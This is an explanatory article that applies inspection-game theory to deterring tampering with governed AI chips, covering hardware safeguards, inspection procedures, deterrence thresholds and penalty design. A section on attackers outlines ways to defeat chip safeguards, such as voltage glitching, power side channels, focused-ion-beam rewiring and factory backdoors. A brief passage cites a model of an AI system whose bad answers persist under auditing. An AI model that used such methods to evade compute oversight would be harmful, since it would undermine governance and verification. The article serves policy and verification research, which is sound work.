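# Inspection games and the deterrence of tampering with governed AI chips

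## What is an inspection game, and why use one for AI chips?

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector and an inspected party. The inspector wants the other side to follow a rule but can make only a limited number of checks. The inspected party may gain by breaking the rule in secret, and plans any violation with the inspector's habits in mind. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, write that the analysis aims to find the best inspection scheme, ideally one that leads the inspected party to behave legally. The first models dealt with nuclear test bans and disarmament. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, list later uses in tax inspection, the auditing of accounts, environmental protection and quality control.

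AI chips are a newer candidate for inspection games. Data centres train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised processors, called accelerators, that work together. Several proposals would regulate who may use accelerators, where, and for what. A governed AI chip is an accelerator whose use, location or configuration is limited by a rule, and which has built-in safeguards that help report compliance or enforce the rule. The rule may come from an export licence, a national law or a treaty. Tampering means secretly disabling, altering or bypassing the safeguards.

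### What the safeguards do, and who can defeat them

A nuclear inspector can tell power-station fuel from weapons material by measuring how highly a plant has enriched its uranium. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one. This is why there is interest in having the chip itself keep a record or block prohibited computations.

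Metering counts the operations that a chip performs, and logging stores occasional fingerprints of what it is computing. Attestation lets a distant party confirm which firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) the chip is running, because the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Trusted servers check the chip's location by timing its replies to coded challenges. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply means the chip is nearby. An operating licence is a cryptographic key that the chip needs at regular intervals to keep working. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, compares this to the product licences that unlock proprietary software.

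Other designs build more of the control into the hardware. Some cap the speed of the links between chips, so that an owner cannot join them into a cluster big enough for the largest training runs. The off-switch in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) consists of thousands of independent security blocks spread through each chip, so that defeating one achieves little. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that screens everything going in and out. If someone forces the enclosure open, the mechanism wipes the secrets inside and permanently disables the accelerator.

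These ideas are at very different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms for readiness. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has signed firmware and remote attestation, and Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term. On-chip metering and hardware off-switches still need research and development.

All of them are difficult to secure because the owner has the chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) reports that hardware security specialists generally believe unlimited physical access is enough to undermine a chip's attestation and its checks on firmware. CNAS likewise notes that chipmakers do not usually design the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

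Such an attacker's methods depend on its budget. In Ansari's account, a firm that wants to escape reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in the firmware or the licence check. A better-equipped group could disturb the chip's voltage at the moment it checks a licence, or work out secret keys from tiny variations in power use. A state with a semiconductor laboratory could strip the packaging and rewire circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks this attack is implausible across thousands of chips, because someone has to edit each one individually, and considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state.

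Engineers may narrow the gap. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that researchers are actively working on tamper resistance against states, and gives estimates of 18 months to four years for developing it. It also notes that the existing standard for secure hardware, FIPS 140-3, did not explicitly cover such adversaries. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count built-in chip features as one of six layers of verification, and expect that this layer can probably be circumvented until the research makes substantial progress.

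Preventing tampering would still be better, if it worked. Petrie and colleagues argue that AI could become so powerful that a single violation does irreversible harm or leaves nobody able to punish the violator. But when they wrote, they were uncertain how much security their design could achieve. In the meantime, a second line of defence is to detect tampering after it happens.

Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip physically, in ways that an owner would find hard to hide from a later examination. Tamper-evident packaging, which shows marks when someone opens it, would make hiding the damage harder still. CNAS suggests that tamper evidence could provide enough security wherever occasional physical inspections are possible. Tamper evidence may also be available sooner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a best-effort enclosure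 for accelerators, perhaps using seals, locks and cameras, that data centres could have within one to three years.

Shavit's argument covers only attacks that go through the package, because a factory backdoor or a purely logical flaw need not damage the package. For backdoors, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors evaluate the chip designs and test a small random sample of new chips against them.

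### One inspection, step by step

Shavit describes what checking a single chip would involve.

1. The inspector picks serial numbers at random from a register of the owner's chips.
2. The owner provides access. Either the inspector travels to the data centre, or the owner removes the servers and ships them to a neutral site, taking out sensitive parts such as storage first. Owners who do not want inspectors in the building may prefer the second arrangement.
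3. The inspector reads the chip's serial number and compares it with the one requested. A match confirms that this is the sampled chip, and that the owner has not quietly resold it.
4. The inspector reads the log. In Shavit's scheme the firmware copies part of the chip's memory at random moments and keeps a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy, which the inspector checks against the owner's records of its training runs.
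5. The inspector looks for physical signs that someone has interfered with the logging, for example with the mechanism that admits only authorised firmware.

An owner who refuses to cooperate gives grounds for suspicion, much as in a financial audit. The inspector also does not need to open every chip, because a large violation involves many chips and a random sample has a good chance of including at least one of them.

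Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, draws nearly the same procedure from the history of arms control. In what Baker calls "tampering detection inspections", inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, the operator produces them, and the inspectors verify that nobody has altered them. The inspections would cover data centres, storage sites and newly produced chips. Baker recommends short notice and random timing, and adds video surveillance as a separate way to catch tampering as it happens. Baker does not specify what the physical examination involves, so Shavit's proposal is the more useful guide to that step.

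Both schemes depend on many assumptions. Shavit assumes that the inspector knows which chips the owner has, which requires monitoring the supply chain, and that chipmakers sign only firmware that does the logging. Hundreds of thousands of older chips fall outside the scheme, and many of them lack the necessary security features. Some newer chips would also need exemptions, because no method yet reliably distinguishes AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Shavit also assumes that the owner is a "covert adversary", who will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant, so the scheme does not address owners who are willing to cheat openly.

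Baker assumes a treaty is already in force under which states have agreed to keep certain design features in their chips, declare every chip's location and identifier to an international organisation, and hold data-centre chips only in approved kinds of facility. The scheme aims to catch tampering with large numbers of chips, though it may miss a few altered ones. Baker presents it to show that methods with a track record in nuclear verification could detect such tampering, and explicitly not as a policy recommendation.

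Newer proposals still include inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of enforcement measures for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, among them all four that use on-chip verification. The comparison covers technical feasibility, not penalties. But an owner deciding whether to tamper will consider both the penalties and the chance of being inspected, and an inspection game describes that decision.

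### Two players and four outcomes

In an inspection game, an owner of governed chips chooses whether to comply or tamper, and an inspector chooses whether to check the chips that month, without either seeing the other's choice. An owner who complies earns the ordinary return from the chips, which is set at zero. Tampering brings the owner an additional gain if it goes unnoticed, perhaps from a forbidden training run, and a loss if the inspector finds it, such as a fine or the end of further chip supplies. The inspector pays for every check, whether or not it uncovers tampering, and does worst when tampering goes unnoticed.

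Kolokoltsov and colleagues give the simplest version in numbers, which carry over to chips as follows.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner tampers | Owner −1, inspector +1 | Owner +2, inspector −2 |
| Owner complies | Owner 0, inspector −1 | Owner 0, inspector 0 |

The inspector's +1 represents a fine it collects. A treaty inspector is unlikely to see a discovered violation as a win, but the same reasoning applies as long as the inspector is better off catching tampering than missing it, even after paying for the inspection.

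None of the four cells in this table is an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If the inspector checks, the owner does better by complying. If the owner complies, the inspector saves money by not checking. The owner then does better by tampering, which makes the inspector want to check again.

Ticket checks on a tram network are a familiar inspection game. If every tram had an inspector, nobody would dodge the fare, and the company would have little reason to keep paying for inspectors. If inspectors worked only on Mondays, people would dodge on the other days. So the company checks trams at random, perhaps one in ten. This is a mixed strategy, in which a player fixes the probabilities and leaves each choice to chance. Passengers also mix, since some share of journeys goes unpaid. The share of trams checked and the share of journeys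 unpaid are in equilibrium when there are just enough checks that dodging pays no better than buying a ticket, and just enough dodging that the checks are worth their cost.

With the payoffs in the table, the game is in equilibrium when the inspector checks with probability two-thirds and the owner tampers with probability one-quarter. Tampering then gives the owner an average payoff of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = 0, the same as complying. The inspector averages −½ whether checking (¼ × 1 + ¾ × (−1)) or not checking (¼ × (−2)). Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. These payoffs are only illustrative, and others would give different probabilities.

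This balance is uncomfortable for the inspector because the owner tampers a quarter of the time. Some tampering has to remain, because without it the checks would not be worth making and the inspector would stop. The inspector can escape this balance by committing to a checking rate in advance. A tram company could, for instance, announce its rate and bind itself to it through a long contract with the firm that supplies the inspectors. Passengers would then face known odds that will not fall when everyone starts paying. If the rate is slightly above the point where passengers are indifferent between buying a ticket and riding without one, every passenger who weighs the odds buys a ticket. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, meaning that the inspector publicly commits to an inspection probability before the inspected party chooses. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection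 games*, consider the idea a natural fit for this kind of game. It works only if the promise is believable, because a company whose passengers all pay has a strong incentive to cut the inspectors.

### From test bans to safeguards agreements

Concern about deterrence predates the mathematics of inspection games. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ikle (1960) examined the idea that the risk of detection will not stop a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. Ikle considered possible consequences ranging from the reaction of world opinion to military measures by the injured country.

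Two years later, also at RAND, Dresher (1962) modelled the inspector's side of the problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The problem was a game rather than a statistical exercise because the other side could tamper with the population from which the inspector drew the sample. Harold Kuhn studied similar problems in 1963. Michael Maschler generalised Dresher's model in 1966; according to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, a violator in Maschler's version could escape exposure by accepting a loss between zero and the full penalty.

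Much of this early work used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games suit a contest better than a treaty, where both sides may prefer compliance to a violation that is detected. Later researchers, notably Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, gave each player separate payoffs and allowed for inspections that miss a violation or accuse an innocent party. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the field's attention to accounting for nuclear material, which involves measurement errors. From about 1985, new missile, conventional-forces and chemical-weapons agreements raised further problems, as did the apparent failures of nuclear verification in Iraq and North Korea.

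The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, applies the same reasoning in its basic rules. Paragraph 28 of *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972, known as INFCIRC/153) sets two objectives. The first is the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and the second is "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The agency therefore does not promise to make diversion impossible or to notice every missing gram. The paragraph also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors need not prove that anyone was building a bomb. A rule for chips could likewise treat a broken seal as a violation regardless of what the owner then computed.

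Ansari recommends adopting the IAEA's standard for governed chips, so that an attack on the hardware leaves evidence that someone can find later. The IAEA's own explanation of its safeguards shows a weakness in this parallel. It says that deterrence matters in very few cases, if any, because states enter these agreements voluntarily. A firm that accepts conditions on its chips only because it cannot buy them otherwise may feel much less committed to the rules, which would make deterrence more important.

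## How likely must detection be before tampering stops paying?

Suppose an owner of governed chips is deciding whether to tamper with them, and cares only about the average result. Let p be the detection probability, G the gain if nobody notices, and L the loss if the inspector finds out. Both G and L are relative to complying, which counts as zero. Tampering goes unnoticed with probability 1 − p, so on average it brings the owner

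(1 − p)G − pL.

Tampering stops paying when this average is zero or less, which happens when

p ≥ G/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' game, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1, so the threshold is two-thirds, the same as the inspector's equilibrium rate of checking.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) derives this condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty, and a version of it for public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare if no inspector comes, and otherwise pays the fine instead of the fare. So G is the fare, L is the fine minus the fare, and the threshold is the fare divided by the fine. If a ride costs €3 and the fine is €60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough. Avenhaus notes that Munich's actual figures roughly satisfied this rule.

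Only the ratio of loss to gain affects the threshold.

| Loss if caught | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|
| L = 0.25G | 80% |
| L = G | 50% |
| L = 4G | 20% |
| L = 9G | 10% |
| L = 99G | 1% |

Heavier penalties have diminishing returns. Raising the loss from a quarter of the gain to four times the gain lowers the threshold by 60 percentage points. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1%, a drop of only nine points, requires raising the loss from 9 to 99 times the gain.

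As a running example with invented figures, suppose an owner would gain $100 million if tampering went undetected and lose $900 million if the inspector found it. The threshold is then a 10% chance of detection. On average, the owner would earn $50 million by tampering if the chance were 5% and lose $50 million if it were 15%.

The inspector has to estimate the owner's gain as well as set the penalty, and underestimating the gain can leave tampering profitable. If the true gain is 300, the threshold is 25%. An inspector who assumed a gain of 100 and chose a detection probability of 10% would leave the owner with an average profit of 180.

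### What moves the threshold

L is a net figure and is easy to overstate. A firm that has trained a model on tampered chips may still have a copy of the model after inspectors discover the tampering. Let k be the share of the gain that a caught owner keeps, and S the sanction it pays. The net loss is then S − kG, and the condition becomes

p ≥ G/((1 − k)G + S).

With a sanction of 900, the threshold hardly depends on whether a caught owner keeps the gain. It is 10% if the owner keeps nothing and 11% if it keeps everything. With a sanction of 150, the threshold rises from 40% to 67%. If S is smaller than kG, a caught owner still does better than one who complied, so no detection probability is high enough to deter tampering. For example, an owner who keeps a gain of 100 and pays a fine of 80 is still 20 ahead.

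A finding may also lead to nothing. The owner may dispute the evidence, or the government responsible may prefer not to act. If a finding brings a sanction only with probability q, and the owner otherwise keeps the whole gain, then the product of the two probabilities has to reach the threshold:

pq ≥ G/(G + L).

In the running example, if half of all findings lead to a sanction, the inspector needs a detection probability of 20% to deter tampering. If fewer than one in ten findings do, even perfect detection is not enough.

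When several states must agree on a sanction, q depends on their voting rule. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies an attacker facing a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate, and finds the same threshold, with the probability of retaliation in place of p. Suppose four states vote on a sanction for tampering, and each supports it with probability 80%, independently of the others. At least three support it 82% of the time, so a majority rule raises the required detection probability from 10% to 12%. All four support it only 41% of the time, so a unanimity rule raises the required probability to 24%. Aambø concedes that real allies share intelligence and influence each other. If they tend to vote alike, a unanimity rule would raise the required probability by less.

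Sanctions can take years to arrive. An owner who discounts the future at an annual rate r treats a loss that comes after T years as if it were L/(1 + r)^T today, so the condition is

p ≥ G/(G + L/(1 + r)^T).

At an annual discount rate of 10% and a delay of five years, the loss of 900 shrinks to 559 and the threshold rises to 15%. An owner who expects industry leadership to be settled in the next few years may discount much more steeply. At 50% a year, the loss shrinks to 119 and the threshold rises to 46%.

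Suppose these complications occur together, so that the owner keeps everything it gained, the sanction of 900 comes after five years at a discount rate of 10%, and only half of all findings lead to a sanction. The inspector then needs a detection probability of 100/(0.5 × 559), or 36%. None of the three assumptions is extreme, but together they more than triple the required probability.

Repeated inspection helps the inspector. If an owner has to keep its tampering hidden through t inspections, and each independently has a chance p of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

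1 − (1 − p)^t.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. A single audit has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three annual audits raise that to 69%. In the running example, twelve monthly inspections reach the required 10% if each has a 0.9% chance of detecting tampering.

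That figure applies to an owner who gains nothing until the year is over. If the whole gain arrives in the first month, a single inspection must have a 10% chance of detecting the tampering. Deterrence therefore depends on the probability of detection within the time the owner needs to profit.

The assumption that inspections are independent is more doubtful. If inspectors miss an altered chip because their method cannot reveal that kind of alteration, they will miss it next month too. Suppose that half of all ways of tampering are invisible to them, and that each inspection has a 20% chance of revealing any of the others. The average chance of detection is then 10% per inspection, and the formula gives 72% over twelve inspections. The true average over twelve inspections is 47%, and more inspections can never raise it above 50%.

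Even 47% is too optimistic if the owner knows which methods are invisible, since it will choose one of those and run no risk. So p should be the chance of detecting the owner's best available method, because an average over all methods can badly mislead. Similarly, according to Avenhaus, fines on Munich's trams and trains covered only about half the cost of the ticket inspectors, partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

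### Why not simply raise the penalty?

Inspections are expensive, and under the threshold formula, increasing the loss from getting caught seems to be a cheaper way to deter tampering. In the running example, raising that loss from 900 to 9,900 would lower the threshold from 10% to 1%, and the inspector could do perhaps a tenth of the work.

The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its classic form in a 1968 essay, reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). The essay treats offenders as people who break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Catching them takes police and court time, whereas a fine only transfers money. If offenders care only about the average outcome, the state can lower the probability of conviction, raise the fine in proportion, and have the same number of offences at less cost. In the limit, the best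 policy combines an enormous fine with a probability of conviction close to zero.

Becker did not expect the limit to hold in practice. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States had found that offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In Becker's theory, this means that the offenders like risk, and a rare, heavy penalty deters them less than a frequent, light one with the same average punishment. It is unclear whether firms that own AI chips like risk, but a firm that expects to fail without more computing power has a reason to gamble.

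Becker also observed that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. In the formula, this means q falls as L rises. If raising the loss from 900 to 9,900 made a sanction ten times less likely, the inspector would need the same 10% detection probability as before. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, add that people regard very high sanctions for minor harms as unfair. They also note that violators settle out of court because they expect to suffer less that way, so settlements dilute deterrence unless the state raises its penalties.

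A court cannot collect more than the violator has, however large the fine. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Shavell was modelling accidents, but the same limit applies to deliberate tampering. Suppose the law sets the loss at 900 but the firm that holds the chips is worth only 400. The probability of detection needed to deter tampering then rises from 10% to 20%. If the holder is a shell company worth 25, it rises to 80%. Raising the official penalty would not change either figure.

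Polinsky and Shavell mention firms that hide assets by moving them to related legal entities or offshore accounts, which suggests that a regulator of governed chips should care about who controls the registered owner. They discuss prison for the employees responsible, which can deter people who could not pay a sufficient fine. They also suggest punishing a dangerous act itself rather than waiting for harm. The expected harm from an act is smaller than the harm that results if things go wrong, so a smaller sanction can deter the act, and a violator is more likely to be able to pay it. This is another reason to treat a broken seal on a chip as a violation in itself.

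The best-known reply to Becker concerns people choosing between a small offence and a large one. Stigler (1974, first published in 1970) pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. To maintain what economists call marginal deterrence, penalties need to rise with the offence so that people always have a reason not to do something worse.

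The same problem would arise if a firm lost all future chip supplies for tampering with any number of chips. Suppose that tampering with a few chips is worth 100 to the firm, tampering with thousands is worth 1,000, and the loss is 900 either way. At a detection probability of 10%, the small violation brings nothing on average and the large one brings 810. To deter the large violation as well, the inspector would need a detection probability of 53%, or a loss of 9,000.

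Both remedies are possible. Stigler expected the authorities to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously, and a violation involving thousands of chips leaves more for an inspector to find. But Polinsky and Shavell warn that making room for steeply graduated penalties may push the sanctions for small offences so low that they no longer deter anyone. If the regulator reserves the maximum penalty of 900 for large violations and charges 90 for small ones, the detection threshold for a small violation worth 100 rises to 53%.

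Becker and Stigler also disagreed about whether an offender's gain should count as a benefit to society. Becker counted it, but Stigler doubted that any society values what someone gains from murder or arson. The answer affects how large a fine should be. In the standard model that Polinsky and Shavell describe, the ideal fine is the harm divided by the detection probability, so that people offend only when their gain exceeds the harm. If tampering did harm worth 50 and the detection probability was 10%, the fine would be 500. Tampering would then lead to an average fine of 50, so an owner who stood to gain 100 would still do it. That may be sensible for minor pollution, but a rule that prohibits certain training runs outright is meant to stop them however profitable they are, so its penalties should depend on the violator's gain.

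### Deterring, reassuring and catching

Even a low probability of detection can deter tampering, because the owner only has to expect to lose more than they gain on average. At the threshold in the running example, an owner who tampered anyway would get away with it nine times out of ten.

Verification can have aims other than deterrence, and each aim requires a different probability of detection. An IAEA booklet on nuclear safeguards (1983) lists three aims: to assure others that a state has diverted no material when that is true, to deter a state that is contemplating diversion, and to detect diversion if it happens.

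A clean inspection provides little assurance if the inspection was unlikely to detect tampering. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is tampering with governed chips, and an inspection with a 10% chance of detecting tampering finds nothing. If the government relies on the inspection alone, it should lower its estimate only to 18%. If the detection probability had been 90%, it should have lowered its estimate to 2.4%.

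The government could also reason from incentives. If it is confident that tampering would not be worth the risk for the rival, it can expect compliance without much direct evidence. But the government would have to know what the rival would gain, what loss the rival expects and how the rival could best hide the tampering, and governments in this position may know little about any of these.

Such doubts can do damage even when nobody cheats. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that mutual verification may fail simply because states think it too likely that someone has subverted chip monitoring. They might then demand full visibility into every workload. As a last resort, they might switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, losing the income from running existing models.

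Catching an owner who tampers regardless is harder still. Such an owner may have misjudged the odds, or may want the result so badly that no available penalty matters. G and L then no longer help the inspector choose p, which has to depend instead on how many successful violations are tolerable. Catching 95% of violations within a year of monthly inspections requires each inspection to have an independent 22% chance of detection, about 25 times the chance needed for deterrence in the running example. Detection also has to come within the response window, while a response can still help, so an inspection in December may be of no use against a training run that finished in March.

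The IAEA's goal in 1983 was a 90–95% chance of detection, with a false alarm probability below 5%. For deterrence alone, 90% would be necessary only if a state's loss from exposure were as small as one-ninth of its gain. The agency also wanted to reassure the rest of the world, which helps explain the high figure. The figure covered only the accounting for nuclear material. The agency had no satisfactory way to calculate how much cameras and seals added to the chance of detection, and inspectors of AI chips might have the same difficulty.

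According to the booklet, safeguards should also make secret diversion risky enough that a state which has decided to build a bomb would prefer another route, such as leaving the treaty or building an undeclared plant. The owner of governed chips may also have another route, such as buying unregistered chips. If that route were worth 40 on average, a 6% detection probability would be enough to stop the tampering in the running example, because tampering would then also be worth 40. But the owner would switch to unregistered chips, and the inspector would see a clean record. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore proposes random on-site inspections that extend well beyond the governed devices, to data centres, chip factories, the machines that make chips, and other chips that could be useful for AI.

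### The probability that the owner believes

An owner decides whether to tamper based on the detection probability it believes in, which may differ from the true one. Suppose inspectors would catch tampering 20% of the time, but the owner in the running example thinks the figure is 5%. It expects to gain 50 by tampering, when at the true probability it should expect to lose 100. It therefore tampers, even though the inspector has paid for twice the detection probability needed to deter an owner who knew the true figure.

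An owner may also overestimate the probability of detection. If the true probability is 2% and the owner believes it is 15%, the owner complies, and the inspector has deterred tampering while spending very little on detection. Polinsky and Shavell note that an enforcement agency may keep quiet about its real detection rate in the hope that people will overestimate it. Relying on this is risky because owners may revise their beliefs when they see others tamper without consequences. An owner's overestimate also doesn't help the inspector catch that owner if it tampers anyway.

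Polinsky and Shavell point out that when an agency spends more on detection, people may take time to notice, which makes the spending less worthwhile. For governed chips, a year's delay could cover the whole period in which a particular violation was attractive.

The inspector may not know what the owner believes, either. The IAEA wrote that it could vary the intensity of its safeguards but could not know how a state perceived the risk. It added that detection may not be a meaningful risk to a state that expects no effective sanctions. So the owner's belief about q matters as much as its belief about p, but the agency could say little about q because governments are very reluctant to say in advance what they would do to a violator.

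Some of the disagreement over p may be justified, because the owner knows how it would hide the tampering and how many employees would be involved. If it has found a method that the inspectors have never considered, its low estimate of p is correct. Publishing the inspection rate would correct an owner who underestimates how often inspectors come, but would not change the mind of one who has good reason to think inspections will find nothing.

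## How much should an inspector spend, and does announcing the odds help?

An inspector who pays for every visit may not want to check as often as deterrence requires. A game that predicts how often the inspector would choose to check must include the inspector's costs as well as the owner's gain and loss.

Let c be the cost of an inspection, D the harm to the inspector from undetected tampering, and a the smaller harm from tampering that an inspection catches. Tampering that is caught still does some harm because the owner may already have used the chips, and because a proven violation damages the agreement. Assume for now that an inspection always finds tampering, so the probability of detection equals the probability of inspection.

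| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner tampers | Owner −L, inspector −c − a | Owner +G, inspector −D |
| Owner complies | Owner 0, inspector −c | Owner 0, inspector 0 |

If c is smaller than D − a, no cell is an equilibrium and both sides randomise. The inspector's rate has to leave the owner indifferent between tampering and complying, so it equals the deterrence threshold, G/(G + L). The owner's rate, v, has to leave the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking. Checking costs c + va on average and not checking costs vD, and these are equal when

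v = c/(D − a).

In the running example, the gain is 100 and the loss 900, in millions of dollars. Suppose that an inspection costs 1, undetected tampering does harm worth 500, and detected tampering does 100. The inspector then checks 10% of the time, and the owner tampers with probability 1/400, or 0.25%. The inspector loses 0.0025 × 500 = 1.25 on average. Of that, 0.1 is the cost of inspections and 1.15 is harm from tampering, nearly all of it undetected.

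An inspector who checked every time would lose only 1, because the owner would always comply. But the inspector would not keep checking every time unless it had committed to doing so.

### The paradox of penalties

The owner's tampering rate, c/(D − a), does not depend on G or L. In this equilibrium, a larger sanction leaves the amount of tampering unchanged and makes the inspector check less.

| Change to the example | Inspection | Tampering | Inspector's average loss |
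|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.25% | 1.25 |
| L rises from 900 to 9,900 | 1% | 0.25% | 1.25 |
| G rises from 100 to 300 | 25% | 0.25% | 1.25 |
| c falls from 1 to 0.5 | 10% | 0.125% | 0.625 |
| D rises from 500 to 1,000 | 10% | 0.11% | 1.11 |

With the loss at 9,900, the inspector spends 0.09 less on inspections. The average harm from tampering rises by the same amount, from 1.15 to 1.24, because 99% of violations now go unnoticed instead of 90%. Lowering the cost of each inspection does reduce tampering, because the inspector is then willing to check an owner who is less likely to be cheating.

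This result is often called the paradox of penalties. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, traced the surprise to the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, his name for treating a rational opponent like the weather. Someone without an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, but a driver who wants to speed cannot do the same with the chance of a police patrol, because the police consider drivers' behaviour when deciding where to patrol. This criticism applies to the threshold formula unless something holds the detection probability fixed.

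The same equilibrium occurs in AI training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models one AI system that answers questions and a second that decides whether to audit the answers. In equilibrium, heavier penalties for bad answers lower the audit rate but don't change the rate of bad answers, which depends only on the auditor's rewards.

Tsebelis's argument drew objections the following year. In *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argued that the model should have the players meet repeatedly, and Ordeshook argued that it should include more than two of them. Repetition could matter a good deal for chips. An inspector that will face the same owners for years has a reason to keep checking even when it expects to find nothing, because the owners will notice if it stops.

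Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) show in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the paradox fails if the policy-maker moves first. When both sides move at once, it holds only if they choose among a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough.

A large enough change in payoffs can remove the mixed equilibrium. If a government made compliance worth 101 more to the owner in the running example, perhaps by offering cheap access to approved computing, the owner would no longer gain from tampering even if it went undetected, and would comply without inspections.

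The point about separate options matters more in practice, because an inspector can usually choose how thoroughly to look. Suppose that each extra percentage point of detection costs more than the one before, rising from 0.001 at a detection probability of 1% to 0.01 at 10%. If an owner who is caught loses 900, the inspector must still reach 10%, and it will pay for the last point only if the owner tampers 0.25% of the time. If the owner loses 9,900, the inspector needs to reach only 1%, where an extra point costs a tenth as much and is worth buying at a tampering rate of 0.025%. The larger sanction therefore cuts tampering by nine-tenths, so the strict form of the paradox holds only if every unit of inspection costs the same.

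Real players may also never settle into the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulate citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles. In smaller ones, chance eventually ends the cycle when one kind of behaviour dies out, and high penalties make it more likely that crime dies out. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also have this effect, while intermediate penalties do worst. When inspectors are very scarce, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

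These results are a weak guide to governed chips. In the simulation, nobody can revive a strategy after everyone has dropped it, whereas a chip owner can think of tampering without a neighbour to copy. Whether people behave as the paradox predicts is a matter for experiments, such as those in Rauhut (2015), *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*

### Committing to a rate

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's first exception is the most useful to an inspector, because they can arrange to move first. Maschler introduced inspector leadership in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general proof for games with two choices on each side.

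In the running example, the owner tampers if the announced inspection rate is below 10% and complies if it is above, so the inspector's average loss drops suddenly at that threshold. At 9%, the owner always tampers, and the inspector loses 0.09 on inspections, 9 on caught violations and 455 on missed ones, about 464 in all. At 11%, the owner complies and the inspector loses 0.11. The best commitment is 10%, which gives an average loss of 0.1, compared with 1.25 when the inspector cannot commit. The inspector checks 10% of the time in both cases, but loses less with commitment because the owner stops tampering.

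At exactly 10%, the owner expects neither to gain nor to lose by tampering, but von Stengel proves that it complies in the only equilibrium. If it tampered at 10%, the inspector would announce slightly more, such as 10.1%, but would do better with 10.01%, and better still with a figure even closer to 10%. There would be no best announcement, and so no equilibrium. Maschler had simply assumed that an indifferent owner would choose the option that was better for the inspector, and noted that otherwise the inspector could get almost the same result by going slightly higher.

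That argument is about what an equilibrium requires, but a real owner at the threshold could comply or tamper. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that for almost all possible payoffs in leader-follower games, if the leader's best commitment involves real randomisation, the follower has another reply that is equally good for itself and worse for the leader. They also warn against going only slightly above the threshold, because a follower may accept a small sacrifice or make a small mistake. At an inspection rate of 10.1%, an owner who tampers expects to lose only 1, which is little next to a possible gain of 100. At 15%, it expects to lose 50.

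A safety margin costs little in this example. Each extra percentage point of inspection costs 0.01, while tampering costs the inspector about 460 when the inspection rate is near the threshold. An extra point is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of tampering by at least 1 in 46,000. If the inspector suspects that the owner's true gain may be 300, it can raise the rate to 25% for a total cost of 0.25, a fifth of what it would lose without commitment.

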